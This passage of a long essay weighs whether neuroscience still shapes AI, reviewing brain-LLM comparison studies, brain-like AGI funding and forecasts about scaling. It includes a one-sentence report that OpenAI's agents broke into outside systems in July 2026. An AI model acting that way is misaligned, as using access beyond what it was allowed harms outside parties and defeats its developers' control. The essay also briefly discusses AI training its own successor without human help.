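**Convolutional networks** also came from research on the brain. Hubel and Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to a line at a particular angle in a particular place, while others respond to the same angle over a range of places. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers modeled on these two types of cell, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar design with backpropagation. Convolutional networks came to dominate image recognition only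 after 2012, half a century after Hubel and Wiesel's main paper.

**Temporal-difference learning.** In this case the idea travelled from psychology to AI and then to neuroscience. The method lets a system learn from changes in its own predictions instead of waiting for the final result. At each step it computes an error,

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward it has just received, V is how much future reward it expects from a situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things are going better than expected, and the system raises its estimate for the situation it was in.

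Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the method in the late 1970s and the 1980s, drawing on animal experiments and on A. Harry Klopf's speculation that individual neurons seek pleasure. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice after a cue. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training they fired at the cue instead, and if the juice then did not come, they briefly stopped firing. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained this by proposing that the neurons signal something like δ.

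Zador and colleagues say that insights into animal behaviour and neural activity directly inspired reinforcement learning, and they cite the 1997 dopamine paper as one of their sources. However, Sutton had published his main paper on temporal-difference learning nine years earlier. Animal behaviour did inspire that method, but the dopamine result is a case of AI helping to explain the brain. Another case began in 2017, when AI researchers improved reinforcement learning by having a system predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. In 2020, a team including DeepMind researchers reported signs of the same kind of prediction in the dopamine neurons of mice.

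**Experience replay** is a method in which an AI system stores its experiences and later trains on random samples of them. This prevents it from learning only from its latest experiences, which tend to be alike. In his Asterisk essay, Adam Marblestone describes DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games as partly an echo of replay in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. The neuroscience probably encouraged DeepMind to use the method, but Long-Ji Lin had introduced it to AI in 1992, two years before the best-known evidence of replay in the brain was published. In that 1994 study, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that cells in a rat's hippocampus that had been active together while the rat explored tended to be active together again while it slept.

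The **transformer** is the design behind nearly all LLMs. Its central operation, attention, compares each token with the others in the text, weights them by how relevant they seem, and combines their information using those weights. Zador and colleagues say that attention in the brain "loosely inspired" such networks, and cite earlier work on vision systems that look at one part of an image at a time. Marblestone says the transformer owes little to the brain. The history supports Marblestone's view, since researchers developed this form of attention in 2014 to solve a problem in machine translation, where a network had to compress a whole sentence into a fixed set of numbers.

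Smaller borrowings are harder to trace because people's memories of inspiration are unreliable. Hinton told the panel that dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, came from thinking about how neurons sometimes fail to spike. At other times he has said he got the idea at his bank, which kept moving its tellers around, presumably to make it harder for them to conspire. The main paper on dropout compares it to sexual reproduction. All three could have played a part. Hinton also credited neuroscientists with steering him towards a better unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes on positive inputs unchanged. Most networks of the 2010s used it.

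Neuroscience supplied the basic idea of a neural network and an important design for vision, but psychology did more for reinforcement learning, and the most important invention in AI of the past decade came from engineering. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a paper from a workshop convened by the US National Science Foundation, makes a stronger claim than this record supports when it opens by saying that the major leaps in AI share a common origin in neuroscience.

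### Whether neuroscience matters less than it used to

Zador and colleagues themselves say that neuroscience and AI now exchange ideas far less often, but they give no figures. They note that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that once presented new work in both fields, now focuses almost entirely on machine learning. A different paper with the same main title, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), also describes the fields as only loosely connected.

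In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (2019), Morgan Frank and colleagues analysed references in papers going back to 1950 and found that early AI researchers drew heavily on fields such as philosophy, while modern ones cite mostly mathematics and computer science. This fits a decline in neuroscience's influence but doesn't measure it directly. Citations also miss older influences, since someone who uses a convolutional network today has no reason to cite the research on cats' visual cortex that helped inspire it.

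Hassabis's views changed soon after his 2017 review. On the 2023 panel, he said he had realised four or five years earlier that AI was becoming a matter of engineering and that leading systems were moving away from how the brain works. He still saw room for ideas from neuroscience, for example about memory, but said that "perhaps the peak of that has passed now". He compared the internet to the coal and oil that powered the Industrial Revolution. Researchers had expected to need theories of how a machine forms abstract concepts or connects words to the world, but found that the text people had already written was enough to make a lot of progress without them.

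Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the same panel that there might be one, two or three more big ideas to borrow from neuroscience. He thought finding them would take unusual skill because neuroscientists have collected an enormous number of facts and it is rarely obvious which ones matter. These opinions come from people who had succeeded by scaling, but Hassabis at least had no obvious motive to play down neuroscience, his own field.

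### The dispute over the NeuroAI white paper

NeuroAI is research that uses neuroscience to improve AI, and AI to study the brain. In October 2022, Anthony Zador and 26 co-authors, including LeCun, Marblestone and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, called for more of it. They argued that AI lacked abilities that even simple animals have, such as coping with unfamiliar situations, and proposed an "embodied Turing test" for each species. An artificial beaver, for example, would pass if its dam-building were indistinguishable from a real beaver's.

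Like Brooks, they believed abstract thought was a late and fairly small addition to perception and movement. They expected that once a machine could match a rat or a monkey, the remaining step to human-level AI would be much smaller.

Cameron Berg, an AI safety researcher, saw the paper as good evidence that AGI would be more brain-like than many of his colleagues assumed, because its signatories included senior people at Meta and DeepMind, who could influence what those companies worked on. He also thought studying brains should be much faster than searching for another design from scratch, since brains are the only generally intelligent systems we know of.

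Paul Christiano, who had led work on making language models safe at OpenAI, replied that the trend was in the other direction. He said that scaling simple systems had worked better than nearly all sceptics expected, and that the relative importance of existing insights from neuroscience had been falling steadily. Most researchers had always thought that AI needed something new, and the brain was a popular place to look for it. He argued that this view was losing ground, which could be true even if twenty-seven people held it. As evidence, he cited the 17% of language researchers who had agreed with the strong claim about scaling in the 2022 survey. Before 2018, he would have bet on less than 5%.

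Berg answered that such trends can level off or reverse. Extending Christiano's two figures in a straight line gives 17% + 13 × 3% = 56% by 2035, which Berg doubted anyone would seriously predict. He also said the two kinds of AGI might not exclude each other, because mainstream methods could turn out to do some of the same computations as brains.

Christiano was right about what the paper shows. It called for reviving an approach that it said had declined, and such a call is poor evidence that a revival is under way. The people who wrote it were also far from a random sample of AI researchers, since many had been invited speakers at a conference on neuroscience and AI. A year later, Hassabis's remarks gave no sign that DeepMind was turning back to the brain. But Berg was right that we can't tell from a trend in the value of past insights whether the next important one will come from neuroscience.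 A field can go decades without contributing and then contribute something essential, as the slow progress from studies of cats' vision to convolutional networks shows.

The paper's argument about evolution has held up less well. LLMs learned to write essays and prove theorems before any robot could do what a beaver does, so machines evidently don't have to acquire these abilities in the order animals did. Experts also disagree about the size of the last step, from animal to human intelligence. Hinton told the panel that he had once asked Steven Pinker whether someone who completely understood a rat would be more or less than halfway to understanding human intelligence. Hinton thought most biologists would say most of the way, but Pinker said much less than halfway.

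### Reward functions as the remaining lesson

Marblestone thinks AI researchers can learn something more specific from neuroscience. He divides machine learning into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and believes that researchers have largely mastered the first two but have explored the third much less. An LLM learns mainly from one simple signal, the error in its predictions, whereas he thinks the brain uses many specialised ones.

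The difficulty is that genes would have to set up rewards for concepts they can't encode. Someone can feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist she admires, but no inborn circuit contains the concept of a scientist. Marblestone adopts Byrnes's proposed solution, which is that circuits he calls *Thought Assessors* learn to predict the brain's inborn reactions. Suppose an inborn circuit makes a baby laugh when it detects mild signs of danger in a safe situation, such as tickling. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns of thought tend to come before laughter. As the child's ideas become more abstract, the same assessor can start responding to jokes.

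Evidence from songbirds provides some support for rewards this complex. A young bird memorises an adult's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note was closer to the memorised song than expected, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. These signals weaken when the bird sings to a potential mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. Both findings fit the theory, but neither shows that human brains contain hundreds of Thought Assessors. Marblestone says that testing the details would probably require very large brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years.

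Even if he is right about the brain, AGI may not need these signals. Developers can already reward a model for writing code that passes tests or proofs that a computer can check, without consulting neuroscience. The brain's reward functions might help more where success is hard to define, such as in deciding what is worth exploring. Byrnes himself thinks a few of the brain's inborn drives would be enough to give an AGI its abilities. Marblestone mainly hopes that the other drives will show how to make an AGI care about people, so his argument is a stronger reason to study the brain than to expect AGI to come from studying it.

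### Hinton's case for digital intelligence

Hinton told the 2023 panel that for 50 years he had believed AI would work better if it were a bit more like the brain, but that he no longer really did. He had come to think that digital systems are probably a better form of intelligence, and that evolution couldn't produce them because they use so much energy.

Hinton's main reason is that digital systems can share what they learn. A company can run a thousand identical copies of a model, give each one different data, and average the resulting weight changes. Every copy then benefits from all the data. People can't do this, because one person's synapse strengths would be useless in another person's brain. They have to teach each other slowly through language. He also thinks that LLMs pack much more knowledge into far fewer connections than brains do.

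He added that LLMs had weakened the old argument that brains need less data. He said it had been unfair to compare an MIT student with a network that started with no knowledge, and that the difference is much smaller when the student and an LLM learn a task that is new to both. This is a reasonable point about learning a new task, but by then an LLM has been trained on far more text than any person could read, so the brain may still have a better way of acquiring background knowledge.

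The advantages of copying come from digital hardware, so a brain-like program would have many of them too. Developers could duplicate it, and could merge what the copies learned if its learning algorithm allowed that. Hinton's view is therefore a reason to doubt that resembling the brain is valuable in itself, but it doesn't show that the brain has no useful algorithms left to find. He gave a possible example of one, in which some of the brain's connections may change strength temporarily to hold recent information. AI researchers know how to imitate these "fast weights" but rarely do, because different conversations couldn't then share one set of weights.

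### Who is trying, and with how much money

Another common objection is that nobody should expect AGI from neuroscientists because they aren't trying to build it. Most of them aren't, and Zador and colleagues say that agencies have funded neuroscience mainly to improve health and to understand the brain for its own sake. Byrnes replies that some researchers are explicitly trying to build AGI, and that others can use published discoveries about the brain whatever the research was originally for. Similarly, the Wright brothers read the work on gliding that Lilienthal and Chanute had published.

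Google DeepMind is the richest organisation with roots in neuroscience. Hassabis used to give talks with titles like "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI", and in 2023 he said the company still employed some neuroscientists, which was unusual for an AI laboratory. But its leading models use mainstream machine learning, so its budget can't be counted as funding for brain-like AGI.

Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to work out how the cortex functions and build machines on the same principles. The Thousand Brains Project, which began inside Numenta and became an independent non-profit in 2025, has taken over this work. When the project launched in 2024, the Gates Foundation promised it at least $2.69 million over two years.

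The Astera Institute, a foundation in California, employs Byrnes and supports research on neuroscience and AGI. Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist who signed the 2022 white paper, leads its work on the brain. Astera's founder, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has committed what seems to be at least the high hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade.

Private investors have also shown some interest. In January 2026 a start-up called Flapping Airplanes announced $180 million in funding to develop AI that learns from much less data. Its founders treat the brain as proof that such efficient learning is possible, but they say they don't intend to copy it, despite the company's name.

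These sums are tiny compared with spending on mainstream AI. Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, made about $91 billion of capital investments in 2025, mostly in servers and data centres. At that rate, it invested the equivalent of the Thousand Brains Project's two-year grant about every 15 minutes. Even if Astera spends $1 billion over ten years, Alphabet's investments in 2025 were about 900 times Astera's yearly average. These comparisons exaggerate the difference somewhat, because data centres also serve customers, and because governments spend billions of dollars a year on neuroscience that anyone can use. But little of that research is a search for learning algorithms.

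The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent about $100 million on MICrONS, the map of mouse visual cortex, and Zador and colleagues say its goal was to stimulate new AI algorithms. The project produced an excellent map, but no algorithm from it has become important in AI so far. This is only one project, and its final data came out in 2025, so it is too early to call it a failure.

The difference in funding partly excuses neuroscience's recent record, since few people have been paid to look for ideas that AI could use. It also makes reinvention more likely relative to reverse-engineering. The computer scientist Pietro Perona estimated on the panel that about 50,000 very smart people around the world were trying things out in AI. Sutskever thought AI researchers might soon find that something they had discovered independently has a counterpart in the brain. If what they had discovered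 supplied the main principles of an AGI, that AGI would be brain-like in Byrnes's sense.

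## The argument that today's machine learning already works like a brain

Some researchers think AI developers have already rediscovered how the brain works, at least in outline. This is the first of the seven opinions Byrnes collected. If they are right, brain-like AGI versus mainstream machine learning is partly a false choice, because a company that keeps improving its LLMs is already building something brain-like.

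The neuroscience paper *Brain-AI convergence* (Ohmae and Ohmae, 2026) argues in detail that the brain and today's AI work on similar principles. According to the paper, the cortex and cerebellum constantly predict what will happen next and learn from their errors. This produces a world model, an internal representation of the outside world general enough to work in unfamiliar situations. The brain uses the same model to understand what it senses and to produce movements and speech. An LLM also learns by prediction, uses what it has learned to interpret text, and writes by outputting its predictions. Ohmae and Ohmae think the cortex also has something like the transformer's attention, and that AI developers arrived at these principles independently.

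Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist and computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, says in Discover Magazine's *AI and the Human Brain* that the units in neural network models do something like what real neurons do. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026), d'Ascoli, Rapin and other machine-learning researchers at Meta describe a "striking convergence" between the layers of neural networks and the primate brain. Like many others, they rely on studies that use AI models to predict brain recordings.

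### How researchers compare a model with a brain

The usual method is to give a person and a model the same sentences or pictures and see whether the model's internal activity predicts the person's brain activity. In *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026), for example, seven people listened to autobiographical stories in an MRI scanner. The analysis had four steps:

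1. Run the same stories through an LLM and save the outputs of its units for each word.
2. Line these up with the scans. Blood flow peaks several seconds after neurons become active, so the researchers used the LLM's activity from about 2 to 8 seconds earlier.
3. For each voxel (a small cube of the scanned brain), use nine stories to find a weighted sum of the LLM's outputs that matches the voxel's activity.
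4. Use the same weights to predict the scans for a tenth story, and compare the predictions with the real scans.

The third step is a linear map. If X is a table of the LLM's activity at each moment and y is the activity of one voxel, the researchers choose the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖².

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the map to fit noise in the nine stories. λ sets the size of the penalty. The score is the correlation r between the predicted and real activity in the tenth story, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

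Researchers keep the map simple so that it can't compute much itself. If a weighted sum is enough to predict brain activity, the LLM must already represent the relevant information in an accessible form. Noise in the scans prevents any model from scoring 1, so researchers also estimate a "noise ceiling", the best score the data quality allows.

### What the studies have found

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) tested 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings from 20 people in total. The best models predicted nearly 100% of the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings, a limit called the noise ceiling. But in the largest dataset that ceiling was a correlation of only about 0.32, so a model that reached it would account for about a tenth of the variation in the raw signal (0.32² ≈ 0.10).

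Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better, while skill at other language tasks made no clear difference. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language. Some untrained models with random weights also matched the brain fairly well, which suggested that their architecture resembled the brain's in some useful way.

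Electrodes give more precise timing than MRI. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of their brains listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers compared the recordings with every layer of two LLMs, GPT2-XL and Llama 2, and found that deeper layers corresponded to later activity in the brain's language areas. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* used similar recordings and found that larger models predicted brain activity better.

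The largest recent study is Meta's. D'Ascoli and colleagues trained a model called TRIBE v2 on 452 hours of brain scans from 25 people who watched videos or listened to speech, then tested it on 695 other people. For the 176 people with the cleanest data, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response. This was about twice as good as predicting the average from a typical member's scan. TRIBE v2 also reproduced some classic results. For example, when the team gave it pictures of faces, it predicted activity in an area known to respond to faces.

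TRIBE v2 is better evidence that AI can predict brain activity than that AI resembles a brain. It feeds the internal activity of existing language, sound and video models into another large network trained on brain scans. This network predicted brain activity better than a linear map given the same inputs. But the more a network learns from brain data, the more it can make up for differences between the original models and the brain.

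A model can also predict responses to faces and speech well while missing something basic about the brain. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that Meta's original tests of TRIBE v2 left out retinotopy, the way neighbouring points in a scene activate neighbouring points in the early visual cortex. TRIBE v2 works from visual features averaged across the picture, so it may have lost much of the information about where things are.

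### What else could produce a high score

Mariya Toneva, who studies language in brains and machines, gives an example of how these scores can mislead. LLMs trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes sound. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026), Toneva explains that longer written words usually have more sounds, so an LLM that tracks letters can predict the response of a brain area that tracks sounds. When her team disrupted the LLM's information about word length, it could no longer predict the auditory cortex. She notes that they caught the problem only because scientists already understand this part of the brain fairly well.

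Simple features can explain much of the founding result too. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) reanalysed the recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart tend to be similar whatever a person is reading. If researchers choose test sentences at random, many of them fall just before or after a training sentence. With test sentences chosen this way, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the scans better than LLMs did.

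Testing on unbroken stretches of text avoids this problem. When the researchers tested this way, sentence length and position accounted for everything the untrained models could predict, which removes much of the evidence about architecture. Those two features, together with a fixed list of numbers representing each word's meaning, explained most of the trained models' scores. Context and sentence structure added only a little.

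That result comes mainly from one dataset of short passages, and other experiments have found more. *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) found a similarity between models and the brain in two language areas that neither individual words nor better prediction could explain. The researchers scrambled each group of 20 words before giving it to a model, to remove the word order. They also trained some models further to predict the story's text, and then compared the versions.

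The similarity may still have little to do with a shared method. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* found that the parts of a language model that best predicted future words matched the brain less well than other parts. It argues that LLMs match brains because they capture many features of language, whatever the purpose of capturing them. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes a related claim, that brains and models acquire similar general representations because they experience similar natural data.

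Even if this explanation is right, the similarity is more than a coincidence. Lepori and Kay (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, separated an LLM's activity into features ranging from general to specific. The general features explained brain responses best, as we would expect if people and LLMs had learned the same main regularities. In some frontal language regions, however, a single measure of each word's unexpectedness predicted responses relatively well.

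The shared information also seems useful. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers altered three small language models to make them match brain recordings less well, and this harmed the models' language abilities. The convergence theory predicts this result, but one would also expect it if brains and models had simply learned useful facts about language.

These studies give fairly good evidence that trained LLMs and adult brains represent some aspects of language in similar ways. But they compare the two after learning has taken place, and brain-like AGI requires the brain's *learning algorithm*. If one person grew up speaking a language and another studied it from grammar books, a scan of either one listening to a story would not show how they had learned it.

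### Where artificial and biological neurons part

The physical differences between brains and artificial networks are easier to establish. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls the 1943 description of neurons as on-off devices "complete rubbish". Neurons also send information through how often they fire. One neuron in maggots, for example, fires faster the more the body stretches, and this single cell has 130 inputs and 200 outputs. Slow-acting chemicals called neuromodulators change how whole networks behave over seconds to minutes. Mac Shine, a neurobiologist at the University of Sydney, says it isn't clear where they would go in an artificial network.

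Stone (2024) adds in *AI versus the human brain* that a typical artificial neuron's output depends only on its current inputs, while a real neuron's also depends on recent ones. A brain remains active when nobody is talking to it, but an LLM does nothing between requests. Software can keep calling an LLM, as it already does in agents, but the activity then comes from that software as well as the network.

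These differences matter to someone trying to emulate the brain. A researcher who wants only the brain's algorithm may be able to ignore many of them, but needs to know which ones change how the system learns.

The most discussed candidate is backpropagation, which sends error signals backwards through the network using the same connection strengths as on the way forward. Synapses mostly carry signals in one direction, and nobody has found a set of return connections that precisely match the forward ones. Stone says researchers generally consider backpropagation implausible in a brain.

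The brain may still use something similar to backpropagation. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues trained networks that used return connections with fixed random strengths to carry error signals back, and the forward connections adjusted until those signals became useful. Their method works less well than backpropagation on hard problems, but it shows that the return connections don't always have to be exact copies of the forward ones. In the predictive theory that Ohmae and Ohmae favour, each level of the cortex produces and uses its own prediction errors, whereas in ordinary LLM training the error starts at the final output.

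Models and brains also learn from very different data. A child hears far less language than an LLM reads, but also sees, touches and acts, and people respond to what the child does. Defenders of convergence can say that the same algorithm would produce different abilities from such different data. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because they could then attribute almost any difference in ability to the data.

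### Whether prediction would explain the brain

The dispute over how much prediction proves has become more important as laboratories build more foundation models of the brain like TRIBE v2. The Transmitter reported in November 2026 that several teams were betting tens of millions of dollars that these models would keep improving with more data, as LLMs have. Meta, Stanford and Neuralink had each released or begun building such a model that year. Brunton and Mineault also debated whether explaining the brain requires a model of the body.

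The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* gives a reasonable explanation for why such models can predict well. It reports that large groups of neurons produce similar patterns of activity in different individuals and often in related tasks. A network can therefore combine many people's recordings and learn what they have in common.

A model can still predict well and be wrong about the mechanism. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions fairly well for more than a thousand years, although it had them moving on circles around circles with the Earth near the centre. Supporters of brain models can reply that a working model is much easier to experiment on than a brain. Toneva proposes studying AI models the way scientists study mice or flies, by changing their parts and observing what happens. She has also trained language models on brain recordings, which she calls "brain-tuning",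 and reports that the tuned models can predict the brain activity of new people listening to new stories.

Most of these recordings are also a limited guide to building AGI, because they show what adults' brains do over a few hours and reveal little about how years of learning produced those brains. A foundation model could predict an adult's scans perfectly without containing the rules by which synapses change. Recordings of the same circuits before, during and after learning would be more useful for finding those rules.

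### The kind of machine learning Byrnes thinks is similar

Byrnes replies that the brain resembles some parts of machine learning much more than others. He sees hardly any safety-relevant overlap between LLMs and the brain. But in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, he says the safety-relevant features of brain-like AGI would have much in common with actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, although the whole algorithm would differ from any known one.

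Such a system has four main parts:

- The **world model** predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action.
- The **planner**, or actor, proposes actions and uses the world model to imagine their results.
- The **value estimate**, or critic, judges how much future reward to expect from each imagined situation.
- The **reward function** scores what actually happens.

Suppose a delivery robot can go through a door or take a longer path. The world model predicts that the door leads to a place from which the critic expects 8 points of future reward. The path would give 2 points at once and lead to a place worth 5. If the system multiplies future reward by 0.9 because it is further away, the options are worth

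door: 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2
path: 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5.

The robot chooses the door, but finds it locked. The critic now expects only 3 points from where the robot is standing. The temporal-difference error, which dopamine neurons also seem to signal, is

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 7.2 = −4.5.

The negative error lowers the critic's estimate for the starting point and makes the planner less likely to choose the door next time. The world model separately learns that the door can be locked.

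In Byrnes's account of the brain, the cortex contains most of the world model and generates plans, the Thought Assessors act as critics, and the Steering Subsystem provides rewards. He thinks the brain has many value estimates instead of one, so it can make separate predictions about food, pain and embarrassment from the same thought.

AI developers have built systems of roughly this kind. DeepMind's MuZero, announced in 2019, learned its own model of Go, chess and shogi and used it to plan, estimating separately which moves were promising and how good each position was. Dreamer, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft by practising inside its own world model, without examples from human players. Both systems are mainstream machine learning, and neither is close to AGI.

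The contrast with LLMs has become less sharp. OpenAI trained its 2022 InstructGPT models with an actor-critic method. The LLM was the actor, a second network estimated value, and a reward model trained on people's preferences scored the answers. Many later LLMs have also been trained with reinforcement learning, though some methods drop the critic. Byrnes can still point to a large difference in where LLMs and brains get their abilities, since an LLM first learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing and a brain doesn't start that way.

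His comparison is mainly about safety, so he gives most weight to how a system acquires its goals. A forecaster should care more about which shared features produce competence. The brain could resemble MuZero in how it acquires goals and an LLM in how it represents language. Evidence from dopamine supports the first resemblance and brain scores support the second, so the two kinds of evidence don't contradict each other.

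### What each answer would mean for a forecast

If LLMs already use the main principles of human learning, human intelligence is a reason to expect that improved LLMs could reach AGI. By Byrnes's definition, that AGI would also be brain-like, even if no one had used neuroscience to build it. But someone who believes LLMs already use these principles has to explain why they need so much more text than a child does and why they don't normally keep learning while in use. What LLMs lack might be small additions, or it might include some of the main principles.

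The forecaster would also have to stop treating the two routes as mutually exclusive. Suppose that she gives a 50% chance to AGI through mainstream machine learning and 40% to brain-like AGI, including a 25% chance of a system that is both. The chance of at least one is

50% + 40% − 25% = 65%,

although adding the two headline figures would give 90%.

If LLMs and brains share only some of what they have learned, the routes remain separate. Brain scores would then be mild evidence against needing to copy the brain, because engineers would have reached similar representations by a different method. If Byrnes is right about actor-critic systems, reinforcement-learning researchers might reinvent the brain's algorithm with little help from neuroscience. If the brain learns in a way that no current method resembles, the mainstream route could still succeed, but brain-like AGI would require a discovery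 that more computing power might not provide.

The routes could also merge gradually. An AI company might add more reinforcement learning to its LLMs, then a better world model, then a way to keep learning from experience. Each change could be a modest improvement to an existing product. The ideas might come from a mix of neuroscience, engineering, and models that neuroscientists had tuned on brain recordings.

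Asking where the final system's competence came from might not settle which route succeeded. Suppose the system completes 90% of a set of long projects. Without its training on text, it completes none, because it can't understand the instructions. Without learning from its own experience, it completes 40%. These drops of 90 and 50 percentage points add up to more than the 90% the system achieved. The two components work together, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

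Forecasters can avoid some of this argument by agreeing in advance on narrower questions, such as whether the first AGI's weights change while it works, whether it plans with a learned world model, and whether its developers used a particular finding from neuroscience. People could check the answers even if they never agreed on what to call the system.

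## The dispute over whether scaling current systems will reach AGI first

Two of the opinions Byrnes collected are forecasts about mainstream machine learning. Some people expect it to reach AGI so soon that no other approach will have time to compete. Others think LLMs are a dead end. Both views have supporters who helped invent today's methods.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic expect

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have met the first target and gave March 2028 as the date for the second. It defines an intern-level system as one that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including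 some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

An automated AI researcher might be useless at law or medicine, so it would not necessarily be AGI. But it could speed up work on whatever AI still lacks. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discusses the extreme case, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. The company says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

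Anthropic gives two main reasons. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, and if that continues, in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person weeks. The company also thinks that AI rarely advances through brilliant new ideas, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work that Claude is already good at.

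How much this would speed up research depends on what remains for people to do. If agents take over a share *a* of the work and do it *s* times faster, the whole project goes

1 ÷ (1 − a + a/s)

times faster. With 95% of the work automated and done ten times faster, the project goes about 6.9 times faster. But suppose half of the project's time is spent waiting for training runs that nobody can hurry, and the agents automate 95% of the rest. The project then goes only about 1.7 times faster. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and says that computing power may become one too.

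The dates also depend on the companies' choices. After OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

Byrnes estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think of LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. He adds that many of them, when asked directly, accept that AI methods could change, but answer every other question as if they won't.

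### Why others expect LLMs to fall short

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, left Meta to found the company AMI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports on a talk where he explained why he considers LLMs a dead end. He wants to build world models that learn largely from video and predict an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every detail. For instance, a driver needs to predict where the other cars will go, but not how each leaf on a tree will move.

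Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", made a different objection in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that LLMs learn what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts. In his view, an LLM has no goal in the world that would make one response better than another. He thought that if we understood a squirrel, we would be very close to understanding human intelligence.

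Sutton's objection applies less well to an LLM that has also been trained with reinforcement learning, because the LLM can be rewarded for results, such as writing a program that passes its tests, without having to imitate anyone. But this learning normally stops when training ends, and Sutton wants an agent that keeps learning throughout its life.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data, and has argued for decades that they need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. In September 2026 he disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra had reached AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

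Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute is more concerned that models can score well by using shortcuts. In 2023 she and two colleagues found that people solved 91% of puzzles involving simple concepts such as "inside" and "above", while GPT-4 solved 33%. In 2025 Mitchell and another team found that OpenAI's o3 was about as accurate as people when it received such puzzles as text. But when asked for the rule behind each answer, o3 was more likely than people to describe a superficial pattern that happened to work.

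Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from brain-like AGI instead of LLMs. His objections are mainly about continual learning and long projects.

### Hassabis and Sutskever

Demis Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever hold intermediate positions. In December 2025 Hassabis said AI companies should scale current systems as far as possible, because these would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. He guessed that AGI would also need one or two more breakthroughs. He said Google DeepMind split its effort about equally between scaling and new ideas.

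Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 to start another AI company, told Patel in November 2025 that the field was returning from an "age of scaling" to an "age of research". He thought models generalise much worse than people do. He compared an LLM to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at it, and a person to a student who practises for 100 hours, does well, and probably has the better career. He expected a system that could learn as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

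Some listeners took this as a prediction that scaling would stall. Sutskever corrected them a few days later, writing that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing. Rising benchmark scores alone therefore can't show that he was wrong.

### The results of 2026

The non-profit organisation METR measures how long a task an AI can complete. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

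P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR's January 2026 table gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in a test that March.

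METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. The January 2026 version of its test had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. If a model completes most of those, it fails too few to show at what task length its success rate would fall to half. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours.

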